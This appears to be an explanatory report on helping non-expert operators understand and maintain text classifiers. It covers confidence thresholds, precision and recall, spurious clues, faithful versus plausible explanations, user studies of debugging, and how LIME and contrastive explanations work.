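# Interfaces that help non-experts understand and maintain text classifiers

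## Text classifiers, the people who maintain them, and why language is hard to explain

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one or more labels from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to filter out spam, social media companies use them to find posts that break the rules, and firms with many customers use them to send each incoming message to the right team. Building a classifier usually requires someone trained in machine learning, but the person who maintains it often lacks that training. This may be someone such as a help-desk agent, a moderator, or a recruiter in charge of a chatbot's set of questions. They know the subject matter and see the classifier's mistakes, but may not know why it makes them or how to prevent them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, language processing and visual analytics (which combines automatic analysis with interactive graphics)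 have built and tested interfaces meant to help.

### From message to label

An online shop's help desk might receive a few hundred messages a day and sort them into topics such as Delivery, Refund, Payment, Login and Damaged item, each handled by its own team. A customer writes, "The parcel came on Tuesday but the lamp is cracked and I'd like my money back." The classifier gives every topic a score, say 0.51 for Refund, 0.44 for Damaged item and the remaining 0.05 spread over the others. In the simplest case, the topic with the highest score becomes the label. Some classifiers can assign several labels, and this message arguably deserves two.

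The highest number usually serves as the classifier's confidence, its own score for how likely the label is to be right. A label shown without that score hides how close the decision was. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a system that sorts peer reviews by whether a person wrote them, an AI wrote them, or an AI polished a person's draft. By default, the system labels a review "AI-generated" even when it scores 0.51 for AI and 0.48 for human, which is weak grounds for accusing a reviewer.

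The usual remedy is a threshold. If the shop sets it at 0.80, messages that score 0.80 or more go straight to a team and the rest wait for a person to decide. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, describe the same rule for automated decisions in general, where the system accepts the top option if its probability reaches the threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. Raising the threshold reduces misrouted messages but gives the staff more to read. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, define coverage as the share of cases the system handles alone and risk as the error rate among those cases. For *Sem-Detect*, with a threshold of 0.80, the system handled 79% of reviews alone and labelled 94.7% of those correctly.

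All this depends on the scores being well calibrated, which is not guaranteed. If they are, about 80% of the messages that get 0.80 have the right label. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state a confidence along with an answer, and Rafe and Das cite earlier work in which this confidence was too high. The evidence is somewhat mixed, though, as *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found stated confidence the best calibrated of the three signals it compared. Even so, with a 5% limit on errors, only 11% to 20% of the grades qualified for automatic handling in the best runs. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, so a threshold in the middle may hold back almost no grades. The study recommends looking at the scores a system produces before choosing a threshold.

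Sun and colleagues also found that on yes-or-no tasks, across 25 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence offered only 1 to 13 distinct levels at which to set a threshold. An operator who wants the 70% of messages with the highest confidence to go through automatically may find that one setting passes 55% and the next passes 90%. A slider would suggest finer control than the score allows.

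### Counting the mistakes

Confidence is the classifier's own estimate. To measure how often the classifier is right, the shop needs a test set of messages whose correct topics people have established and which are used only for measuring. With a test set of 200 messages, the counts for the topic Refund might look like this:

| | Classifier assigned Refund | Classifier assigned another topic |
|---|---|---|
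| Message is about a refund | 30 | 20 |
| Message is about something else | 10 | 140 |

Precision is the share of a label's assignments that are correct. The classifier assigned Refund 40 times and was right 30 times, so its precision is 0.75. Recall is the share of texts that should have a label and receive it. Here, 50 texts should have been labeled Refund and 30 were, so recall is 0.60. Low precision puts messages meant for other teams in the refund team's queue, while low recall leaves refund requests in queues the refund team never checks.

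F1 combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average would be. A classifier that put every message under Refund would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. The ordinary average of those is 0.63, which makes the classifier look better than it is, while F1 is 0.40. Accuracy can also be misleading. The classifier in the table gets 170 of 200 decisions right, or 85%, but one that never assigned Refund would get 75%.

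The threshold also affects these figures. If messages below it count as having no label, raising it usually improves precision but never raises recall. Each topic has its own table, and an average over a hundred topics can hide one that fails completely.

This arithmetic is easy, but few people outside machine learning use it. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026), a report on building such tools for non-technical colleagues, notes that going beyond spot checks of individual labels takes some knowledge of machine learning, and that even researchers vary in how well they know the standard measures.

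### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest kind of classifier that operators still encounter counts and weighs words. In training, it goes through messages that people have already labelled and computes a weight for every word and topic, which measures how strongly the word points to the topic. For Refund, "money" might get a weight of +1.1, "back" +0.9, "parcel" −0.2 and "cracked" −0.4, with most other words near zero. The message about the lamp then totals 1.4 for Refund. If it totals 1.25 for Damaged item, a formula turns the two totals into the close pair of scores above. Naive Bayes and logistic regression both work roughly like this. The mechanism is a long list of words and numbers, so a person can in principle see all of it, and can change it by editing a weight, removing a word or correcting the labelled examples. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging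 of NLP Models*, a survey of research on repairing language models with human feedback, note that early work favoured naive Bayes because it is relatively easy to explain and adjust.

A trained neural network turns the words into long rows of numbers and combines them in many layers, so that the contribution of each word depends on the words around it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known starting point for classifiers of this kind. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs fit the labelled examples. The results are generally more accurate than word-weighing, but a reader cannot interpret the internal numbers. An operator sees the message, the scores and whatever explanation a separate method works out afterwards. The operator can change only the labelled examples, and somebody must then train the network again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*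 (2025) points out that the written policy is never used in training classifiers for content moderation, so the classifier has to infer the rule from what the labelled examples have in common. This applies to both word-weighing and neural classifiers. If the shop decides that cracked lamps belong under Refund, the classifier contains no written rule that the operator could edit.

An LLM classifier does have such a sentence. It labels texts by following a prompt, which is a set of written instructions, sometimes with examples: "Choose one topic. Use Refund only if the customer asks for money, and Damaged item if the customer wants a replacement." The operator can read the rule and rewrite it without retraining the model. Many LLM classifiers also produce a written account of their reasoning. A model that OpenAI released in October 2025 takes a moderation policy and a piece of content and returns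 a verdict with its reasoning, which people can inspect. But as with any other neural network, people can't see how the model applies the rule. Rafe and Das cite findings that language models' answers change with the order of the options and with formatting that carries no meaning.

A typed decision model, a relative of the LLM classifier, takes in a text and a question with named options and returns a probability for each option without writing any prose. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) dates the introduction of the first, TypeSafe AI's Jev, to 15 September 2026. An operator can still edit the question and the descriptions of the options, but gets no reasons. Delaunay (2026) warns in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that such bare numbers are easy to over-trust. The same paper audited seven openly available models and found that the "confidence" they report is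 a fixed rescaling of the top probability. Showing both figures in an interface therefore gives the operator no extra information.

Prompting has not yet made trained classifiers obsolete. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the original models in 24 published studies with Jev. With a prompt alone, it matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had learned from the study's own labels. The sample leans towards hard cases, so the exact proportion matters less than the pattern. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) recommends trained classifiers, which cost ten to a hundred times less to run, where the list of labels is stable, and LLMs where it changes quickly. Many organisations will have both. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower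 reasoning model should examine. When such a chain produces a wrong result, the operator must first work out which part caused it.

### The operator among other people

Here, an operator is someone without machine learning training who reviews, corrects or maintains a classifier in use. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) also use the term in *Interpretable to Whom?*, where they treat a system as interpretable only to particular people and distinguish six roles. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are affected by the decisions, data-subjects are the people whose data was used in training, and examiners audit the system. One person can hold several roles. In the shop, the customer with the cracked lamp is a decision-subject, and also a data-subject if the training examples include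 her old messages.

The help-desk agent who keeps the topics in order does not quite fit the scheme of Tomsett and colleagues. They give the job of improving the system to its creators, but this agent has partly inherited that job without the creators' knowledge or tools. This arrangement is common enough. *Transparency in Maintenance of Recruitment Chatbots* (Kuksenok and Praß, 2019) describes chatbots for which two to four recruiters usually end up responsible for the training data. The arrangement also makes sense when developers lack the subject knowledge to judge a classifier's output. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a classifier for medical records, whose developers have little of the medical knowledge needed and may have to ask doctors.

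The three parties want different things from an explanation. The developer looks for faults in the model or the data and can write code to find them. The customer wants to know why her message was misrouted and how to get it to the right place. The operator wants to know which change would prevent similar mistakes, and whether it would cause new ones. An explanation that satisfies a developer or a customer may therefore be little help to an operator.

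### What is peculiar to language

Some of the operator's difficulties would arise with any classifier, but others are specific to text. "I was charged but not refunded" and "I was refunded but not charged" contain the same words but call for opposite responses. A classifier that only counts words cannot tell them apart, and teaching slides from the University of Washington list this loss of word order as a tradeoff for easy computation. A neural network can often tell them apart, but an explanation that scores each word separately does not show which word "not" negates. Meaning can also depend on context outside the message. "It still hasn't arrived" could refer to a parcel or a refund, depending on what the customer wrote the day before.

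A small edit can change a sentence's meaning. Adding "not" reverses it, whereas a photograph of a lamp still shows a lamp after a few pixels are altered. Many methods for explaining a classifier's decision rely on such edits, deleting words and recording how the scores change. Sometimes the deletion changes the message's meaning, and often it produces something nobody would write. Delaunay lists this as a well-known weakness because odd inputs can distort the measured importance of the words.

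Classifiers can also rely on words that are associated with a label only by accident. In 20Newsgroups, a widely used collection of online discussion posts, some punctuation marks appear more often under one topic merely because of how a few contributors wrote. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni explain that classifiers trained on the collection use this punctuation as a clue to the topic. The shop could easily have the same problem if one trade customer sent a large share of the refund requests and ended every message with "Best wishes, Dora". The classifier would learn to treat the sign-off as evidence for Refund. Its labels may be right for months, and a test set from the same months will not reveal the problem. The error will appear when Dora writes to say that she cannot log in and the classifier labels her message Refund.

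Labels are also made of language, and their meanings overlap. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a trend towards longer lists of labels that differ only in nuance. The operator then needs an explanation that compares labels, such as why the classifier chose Refund rather than Damaged item. Words that favour both topics do not explain that choice. The classifier could confuse 10 pairs of topics if there are 5 topics and 11,175 pairs if there are 150, which is too many for anyone to go through pair by pair.

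A label's name may also leave out what people mean by it. In one dataset of hateful posts that Šuppa and Kopčan used, human annotators had applied "Incitement to Violence" to posts promoting hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev, which was given only the label's name, assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators had assigned it to 150. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to unstated conventions of this kind. Stating the conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so they probably explain only part of the shortfalls. Every help desk has such conventions. If staff have always filed complaints about rude couriers under Delivery, for example, that rule may exist only in their heads and in the old labels.

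Checking labels is slow because people must read texts one at a time. At ten seconds each, 300 messages take 50 minutes. Hearst (2009), in *Information Visualization for Search Interfaces*, explains that the eye finds one red circle among blue ones in under a quarter of a second, however many blue ones there are. Someone checking photographs can glance over a page of small pictures and notice the odd one out, but cannot do the same with a page of messages. Nobody can take in a chart while reading, and words are also hard to chart. They have no natural order along an axis, and, as Hearst (2009) adds in *Information Visualization for Text Analysis*, text varies along a very large number of dimensions.

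The last difficulty is that operators easily understand the text themselves. An operator who reads "I'd like my money back" knows at once that it is a refund request, and why. When the classifier also returns Refund, it is hard not to assume that it did so for the same reason. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report a suggestion that researchers favour text classification because lay people find its explanations easy to understand and comment on. But a fluent reader can also supply a good reason for almost any correct label, however the classifier arrived at it.

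### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that are easy to run together. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Suppose the shop's classifier has picked up the accidental clue, and a message arrives that reads "I'd like my money back. Best wishes, Dora". Two explanations of the label Refund are possible:

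- Plausible: "Refund, because the customer asks for her money back."
- Faithful: "Refund, because the message ends with 'Best wishes, Dora'."

An operator would accept the plausible explanation without investigating further, although only the faithful one, which looks absurd, leads to a repair. An explanation can be both plausible and faithful, and in a sound classifier it often will be. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that plausibility is unrelated to whether the label is correct, and compares plausible explanations to the stories people tell afterwards to justify what they did.

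People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They also warn against assuming that an explanation is faithful because it helps people do a task better. For example, a tool could highlight random meaningful words whenever the label is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would catch more errors, even though none of the highlights reflected how the classifier works. Such a tool would help an operator decide which labels to accept but would mislead them about what to fix.

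To test whether an explanation is faithful, we change the text and see whether the label changes. If Dora's message keeps its label without "I'd like my money back" but loses it without the sign-off, that is evidence for the odd explanation. This test shares the problem with deleted words, and other tests rest on other assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of such tests can vary between tasks and models, and treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be completely faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of text. For the shop, an explanation is faithful enough if it leads the operator to Dora's signature.

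## Finding out what operators need to know

An operator who learns that the classifier relies on Dora's signature might remove some of Dora's old messages from the training data, or ask a developer to strip signatures before messages reach the classifier. What she can do depends on how her organisation divides the work, so anyone designing an interface for her has to find out what she can change, what she decides from day to day, and what she asks when a message goes to the wrong team.

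### Two recruitment chatbots

The Berlin company jobpal ran chatbots that answered job-seekers' questions on behalf of employers. Kuksenok and Praß, who worked there, describe two of them, one in English and one in German, at companies with more than 40,000 employees each. When a job-seeker asks a question, for example about parental leave, a classifier matches it to one of 100 to 200 known questions, and the chatbot gives the stored answer. If the classifier's confidence is too low, the question goes to the recruiters, who can also review the chatbot's answers on a dashboard.

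Both classifiers used logistic regression and were right about 70% of the time. They were trained on 1,500 to 5,000 examples, an average of between 8 and 50 per known question. In three months, one chatbot had about 2,000 active users, but only about 250 of them asked anything. Unless those people asked many questions each, most topics came up only a few times, and recruiters had little chance to notice if the chatbot was failing on one.

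At each employer, two to four recruiters looked after the data, but a go-between at jobpal had much of the technical knowledge. The paper calls this person a PM (presumably a project manager). The PMs worked with the client to collect the first questions and answers in spreadsheets, because recruiters already knew how to use those. After launch, the PMs ran analysis scripts that the developers maintained, and suggested to the recruiters which parts of the data to improve. Kuksenok and Praß found that this worked well while a chatbot was being built, but doubted that one central person could sustain the maintenance.

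The go-between was useful partly because errors had mixed causes. Kuksenok and Praß list software bugs, poor data, conceptual misunderstandings and flaws in the design of the conversation, and say that one error may have several of these causes. Suppose the chatbot asks an applicant where she would like to work, she types "Can I work from home?", and it replies with a list of offices. The training data may contain too few questions about remote work, the conversation design may treat anything she types at that point as a place name, or a software bug may have passed her previous message to the classifier. The recruiter's dashboard shows all three as a question with a wrong answer under it, and adding training examples helps only with the first.

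Access to full logs is not always enough to diagnose a system's failures. *AskALCF* (2026) describes an assistant for supercomputer users. The assistant is not a classifier, but it fails in a similar mix of ways. An automatic diagnosis of 2,174 of its replies could not assign 41% of them to any category, mostly because it lacked an assessment of whether the assistant had retrieved the right material. A revised version still left 14% unexplained.

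There were still good reasons to leave the data to recruiters. *Evaluation and Improvement of Chatbot Text Classification Data Quality* (2019), jobpal's companion paper on a data-quality measure called nex-cv, argues that recruiters can connect job-seekers' questions with the employer's goals, and that their work on the data frees developers to improve the model.

It is less clear how closely the recruiters checked the answers. Across all of jobpal's chatbots in one quarter, 70% of questions received an automatic answer, and recruiters approved about 60% of those answers without correction. Kuksenok and Praß interpret this as "a great deal of passive review and agreement with machine suggestions". They may well be right, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell. If 60% of the answers were correct, fully attentive recruiters would also have approved 60%. To find out, someone would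 have to mix in answers known to be wrong and count how many the recruiters approved.

### What untrained people ask when they debug a classifier

The jobpal paper sets out what the go-between needed to know, but it records no questions from the recruiters. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010), a study from Oregon State University, collected such questions from people who had never studied machine learning. The task, familiar to social scientists, was to label each passage of a transcript by what the speaker is doing, such as seeking information or gaining it. Nine students received printed transcripts that they believed a computer had labelled. A researcher had actually labelled them by hand and then changed 30% of the labels at random. The students spent half an hour correcting labels and explaining their reasons, then 20 minutes on a transcript with reasons printed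 beside the labels.

Before they saw any reasons, almost all the students thought the computer looked for single keywords. None thought missing words counted, although in naive Bayes they can. Their ideas of how a computer *should* decide were much richer, and included using phrases, whole passages and links between passages, and ruling out the other labels. After reading the printed reasons, seven of the nine thought the computer used links between passages. Five mentioned probabilities, but they expected these to work like fixed rules, with the strongest keyword always determining the label.

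Kulesza and colleagues conclude that explanations can change a person's mental model, their idea of how a program decides. This is encouraging, but no program produced the labels in their study, so the printed reasons didn't describe how the labels were made. The students absorbed those reasons anyway. Operators would probably also absorb an explanation that misrepresented how a classifier decides.

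In a second study, 74 students and local residents corrected a real program that learned from their labels and from words they highlighted as reasons. Every version listed the features behind each label and marked labels that had recently changed. One version added information about the program's logic, showing which words had influenced a label by being absent and how many passages each rule could affect. Another added information about its output, with a pie chart of its confidence and a bar showing how often it assigned each label. A third version had both additions, and a fourth had neither.

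People using the output version raised their program's F1 by an average of 18% over a program that learned only from their labels, though individual results ranged from a 33% fall to a 204% gain. In the other three versions, including the one with everything, the highlighted reasons made no significant difference, and many of them did harm. Participants found the information about missing words confusing. They liked the pie charts, but one participant let the chart decide whenever unsure, and another felt obliged to agree with the program. Kuksenok and Praß suspected the same deference in recruiters.

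An earlier experiment with email shows in more detail where people get stuck. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes 22 students without a computer science background, who worked in pairs so that they would think aloud. Each pair had a 20-minute tutorial, then 40 minutes to sort 50 messages from the energy company Enron into five folders in a way that would help the program sort later ones. The program had learned from 20 messages per folder. It showed each word as a bar between "Forbidden" and "Required", which the pairs could drag to change how much the word counted towards a folder. They could also choose from nine ready-made questions, such as why a message would go to one folder, why it wouldn't go to another, and why so many predictions had just changed. *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza,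 Wong and colleagues, 2009), the first report of the same experiment, lists all nine.

Each pair hit a barrier 29 times on average, or almost twice for every message they filed. They hit barriers just as often at the end of the session as at the beginning.

| Barrier | Share of all barriers | What the pair could not work out |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 40% | Which word or message to change |
| Coordination | 28% | How a change had affected, or would affect, other messages |
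| Design | about 17% | How to go about fixing the program at all |
| Use | 12% | Which way to drag a bar, or how far |
| Understanding | 3% | Why the program had responded in a surprising way |

Many of the coordination barriers arose because a few changes could sweep dozens of messages into whichever folder already held the most.

Advice on the repair made up 42% of the information the pairs asked for. They wanted to know which words to change, by how much, and what would happen next. Questions about why the program behaved as it did came second, and were especially common after coordination barriers. All but one of the pairs also wanted an overview of the messages, such as how many each folder held. They complained that the program's written answers stayed the same whatever message they were working on.

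The demand for repair advice raises a problem for the menu's design. Kulesza and colleagues had removed questions beginning "How can", reasoning that the answer to "Why didn't" usually contains the same information. That answer may be enough for a programmer, but the students could see which words favoured the wrong folder and still not know which of them to change.

The students were working with strangers' emails, so some of their hesitation must have come from not knowing what belonged where. A help-desk agent would probably choose words more confidently, but her knowledge of the subject would help less with side effects, which depend on the classifier and all the other messages. Most newer classifiers have no bars to drag, but their operators face much the same difficulty when deciding which examples to relabel or which sentence of a prompt to rewrite.

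The email study also compared six pairs of women with five pairs of men. The women met more barriers per session (33.3 against 24.4), but only the difference in selection barriers (14 against 9) was statistically significant. They asked for advice on repairs and strategy about twice as often. They also started with less confidence in their ability (38 out of 50 against 42), and across all pairs, those with less confidence tended to meet more barriers. Thoroughness may explain part of the gap, because considering more words gives a pair more occasions to hesitate. The women worked with 106 different words and the men with 62, though the men filed more messages. Eleven pairs are too few to separate these explanations, and Kulesza and colleagues call for a larger experiment. They also advise supporting both careful and quick ways of working, which is sensible whatever the cause.

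### Questions about one misfiled message

Lim and Dey published a more general list of questions in 2009. They studied context-aware applications, which adapt to circumstances such as a person's location, and sorted what people wanted to know about these applications into types. Lim and colleagues (2019) used the types to choose which explanations an AI system should offer. Six of the types apply to the help desk. In the table, Dora has written that she can't log in, and the classifier has filed her message under Refund.

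| Type | The operator's question | What the answer helps her decide |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did this message go to Refund? | Whether the classifier has learned a bad clue |
| Why not | Why didn't it go to Login? | Whether Login needs more examples or a clearer description |
| What if | Where would it go without "Best wishes, Dora"? | Whether the signature is to blame |
| Inputs | Did the classifier read only this message, or her earlier ones too? | Whether to look for the fault outside the message |
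| Certainty | How close was Login? | Whether a higher threshold would have held the message back |
| Model | How does the classifier choose a topic in general? | What kind of correction could work at all |

None of these is the question the Oregon students asked most, but other researchers have since added some that are closer to it. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) includes "how to be" (what change to the input would produce a given result) and "how to still be" (what changes would leave the result the same). These questions suit a customer who can rephrase her message. The operator can't rewrite Dora's email, so she needs to know which change to the *classifier* would send it to Login, and which other messages that change would also move.

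Some questions are more basic than these. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) collected questions from people without AI expertise, and 87 of them were about basics such as what a deep learning model or an explanation method is. An operator who doesn't know what "confidence" means on her screen will have trouble with a question about certainty.

How often operators want explanations may also depend on the form the explanations take. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) surveyed 25 content moderators, of whom 80% said they had looked at generic explanations only when in doubt and 8% said they had used them consistently. For structured explanations, 60% reported consistent use. Moderators who had seen only generic explanations might have told an interviewer that they hardly needed explanations.

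### Why experts are a poor guide

Many people who work on explanation methods intend them for operators. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed 43 of these people. Of those, 56% named experts in fields other than machine learning as an audience, and 42% had found the methods' results hard to understand or to explain to end users. But researchers can more easily ask fellow specialists what they need, and specialists do different work from operators.

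Battogtokh and colleagues designed SemLa, a visual tool for examining classifiers, with six experts in language processing. The experts wanted to find a model's weaknesses, see how labels relate to one another, and compare explanations. After trying an early version, they also asked for a way to compare models, such as copies saved at different points in training. An operator also wants to know why two labels get confused, but she rarely has a second model to compare, and she has no obvious way to choose between two measures of a word's importance when they disagree. One of the six experts was a client liaison, a job close to that of jobpal's go-between, but even they had seven years' experience with dialogue systems.

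The experts didn't agree either. Battogtokh and colleagues note that a feature one expert ignored was often the most novel to another. Most experts only acknowledged a chart that combined several measures of word importance, but a doctoral researcher who knew explanation methods well singled it out. Battogtokh and colleagues took this disagreement as a reason to resist simplifying. The transcript experiment suggests more caution with operators, because people who had both kinds of extra information did worse than those who had only the output displays. The comparison is loose, though, because the experts were giving opinions of a tool, while the transcript experiment measured results.

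Operators may also differ in how many false alarms they will accept. *TickIt* (2025) describes an LLM system that flags urgent support tickets on a cloud platform. Its categories, such as system failure, customer complaint and asset loss, can be matched to each analyst's responsibilities. An analyst who handles asset losses may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real loss, while a colleague with a long queue of complaints may not.

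### Gathering the needs

Interviews are the usual first step. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), researchers interviewed five practitioners for an hour each about how they find, diagnose and fix failures in LLM applications. Those five were building the applications, so help-desk agents would probably give different answers. Operators may also struggle to say in advance what they will want to know, so it helps to watch them work. The following steps combine practices from the studies above and are not a tested method.

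1. Find the person who actually makes the corrections, and list what she can change. For chatbots, *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) mentions adding and removing examples, fixing wrong labels, and adding, merging, splitting or archiving topics.
2. Sit with her while she deals with a couple of dozen recent mistakes, and write down her questions in her own words before showing her any explanation. Choose the mistakes by reading messages, because records can mislead. In the support system that *AskALCF* describes, 18% of the tickets marked complete had not been resolved.
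3. Trace each mistake with a developer to the data, the conversation design or the software, and keep a count of those that nobody can explain.
4. Beside each question, write the decision that depends on it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) offers a bank of questions, each marked as a concern of domain experts, data analysts or data scientists, which can help to spot those that only a data scientist would raise.
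5. Sketch answers on paper for real messages, and ask her what she would change next and what else that would affect.

When designers don't find out what operators need to know, the interface tends to show whatever numbers the model produces. It may explain a mistake at length but offer no way to correct it, or suggest a correction that only a developer can make. Signs of this problem include operators approving nearly everything, exporting the messages to a spreadsheet to work there, or all asking the same colleague what the display means. Jobpal's recruiters had a dashboard for correcting answers, but the scripts that showed which data needed correcting ran on the PMs' computers.

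## Explaining one decision by pointing to words and features

When an operator asks why a message went to Refund, the interface usually colours some of the message's words. The colours show feature attributions, which score how strongly each word pushed the decision towards or away from a label. For a classifier that counts and weighs words, the interface can take these scores directly from the list of weights. Neural networks and LLMs have no such list, so a separate method has to estimate the scores. The best-known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

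### How LIME works

LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It only has to send texts and receive scores. To explain a message's score for Refund, it goes through five steps:

1. Copy the message many times and delete words at random from each copy, a few from some and many from others.
2. Send every copy to the classifier and record its score for Refund.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original message count for more.
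4. Choose a handful of words and find a number for each. Adding up the numbers of the words left in a copy, plus a constant, should come as close as possible to the classifier's score for that copy.
5. Show the words with the largest numbers, in one colour if they favour Refund and in another if they count against it.

The fourth step is an ordinary regression. If f(z) is the classifier's score for a copy z, g(z) is the total from the simple sum, and π(z) is the copy's weight, LIME picks the numbers that minimise this total over all copies:

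Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The result describes the classifier only in the neighbourhood of one message. A word that matters there may not matter in the next message.

Deleting several words at once helps when a message contains the same clue twice. If a customer writes both "refund" and "money back", removing either one may not change the score. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers restricted to ten words per text, so they knew which words the classifiers used. LIME, which deletes several words at once, found more than 90% of those words. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where a single deletion often has no effect.

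This method makes many calls to the classifier. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction from a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. But if the shop pays for each call to an LLM, explaining one message could cost as much as labelling 5,000.

LIME can expose accidental clues like Dora's signature. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in the 20Newsgroups collection. The classifier got 94% of the test posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

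The researchers then asked crowd workers to choose between this classifier and one trained without many of the accidental clues. The cleaned classifier scored lower on the test posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on new web pages about the two subjects (69.0% against 57.3%). The workers, who knew a little about religion but were not machine learning experts, saw six documents with up to six words highlighted in each. Most of them picked the cleaned classifier, while anyone relying on the test scores would have picked the other one. The task was fairly easy, though, because the workers could compare two classifiers side by side and "Host" obviously has nothing to do with atheism, whereas an operator usually has one classifier and subtler clues.

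### When one word changes another

A sum of separate words cannot describe words that work together. Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and someone wants to know why "not good" scores 0.9 for negative. A two-word text allows only four versions, so LIME can try them all:

| Text | Classifier's score for negative | Total from the simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.9 | 0.725 |
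| not | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| good | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.325 |

If all four versions are weighted equally, the number assigned to each word is its average effect on the score. Adding "not" raises the score by 0.8 when "good" is present (from 0.1 to 0.9) and by 0.1 when it is absent (from 0.5 to 0.6), for an average of +0.45. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.3 when "not" is present (from 0.6 to 0.9) and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent (from 0.5 to 0.1), for an average of −0.05. With a constant of 0.325, the sum for "not good" is 0.325 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.725.

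The display would show "not" in a strong colour and "good" with almost none. "Good" has a large effect both times, but in opposite directions, so its average is close to zero. An operator would conclude that the classifier treats "not" as a negative word and ignores "good". She might also expect "not bad" to count as negative, and nothing on the screen would make her doubt it.

LIME would normally give the full phrase more weight than the other versions. With weights of 1 for "not good", 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, "not" gets +0.66 and "good" gets +0.16, so "good" now appears as evidence that the review is negative. Both results are correct fits to the same four scores. They differ only because of the weights, which the operator never sees.

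Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the classifier behaves in complicated ways even on texts close to the message. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result. Here the gap between 0.9 and 0.725 would be a useful warning. Random deletion also adds some uncertainty, since two runs on a longer message use different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in its explanations. A developer can check how much the explanations vary for a particular classifier by explaining the same message several times.

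### Explaining why one label beat another

LIME explains each label separately. For the message about the cracked lamp, which scored 0.51 for Refund and 0.44 for Damaged item, "parcel" could appear on both lists even though it did nothing to decide between them. A contrastive explanation shows why the classifier chose one label over the other. The simplest kind subtracts each word's contribution to one label from its contribution to the other. If "parcel" adds 0.10 to the score for Refund and 0.12 to the score for Damaged item, while "money" adds 0.30 and 0.02, the differences are −0.02 for "parcel" and +0.28 for "money", so "parcel" almost disappears from the display.

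A method from IBM produces contrastive explanations, which identify the smallest part of a text that is enough to keep its label and what must be absent. For the lamp message, "money back" might be enough for Refund as long as the customer does not mention a replacement. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IT division of a large corporation used the method on a classifier that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The classifier was right almost 95% of the time, but people distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of the contrastive explanations of misfiled complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for the previous method, which resembled LIME.

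That is a big difference, but it was reported by the makers of the method, who do not give the number of experts or complaints. "Reasonable" is also a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness, so the experts may have accepted most of the mistakes too quickly. For an operator, a better measure would be how many explanations led to a repair.

Some evidence suggests that contrastive explanations help people predict what a model will do. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), participants predicted the output of GPT-2, an early language model that continues a text word by word. They did worst with no explanation, and significantly better with contrastive explanations than with ordinary ones. But predicting the next word is a different task from sorting messages. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) studied text classifiers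 directly and found much less difference between the two kinds of explanation. People marked the words they considered decisive in 100 short biographies, both with and without a rival label for comparison. The two sets of words largely agreed, as did the contrastive and ordinary explanations of the classifiers. Contrast may therefore add little when labels are easy to tell apart. It is more likely to be useful for pairs such as Refund and Damaged item, which share much of their vocabulary.

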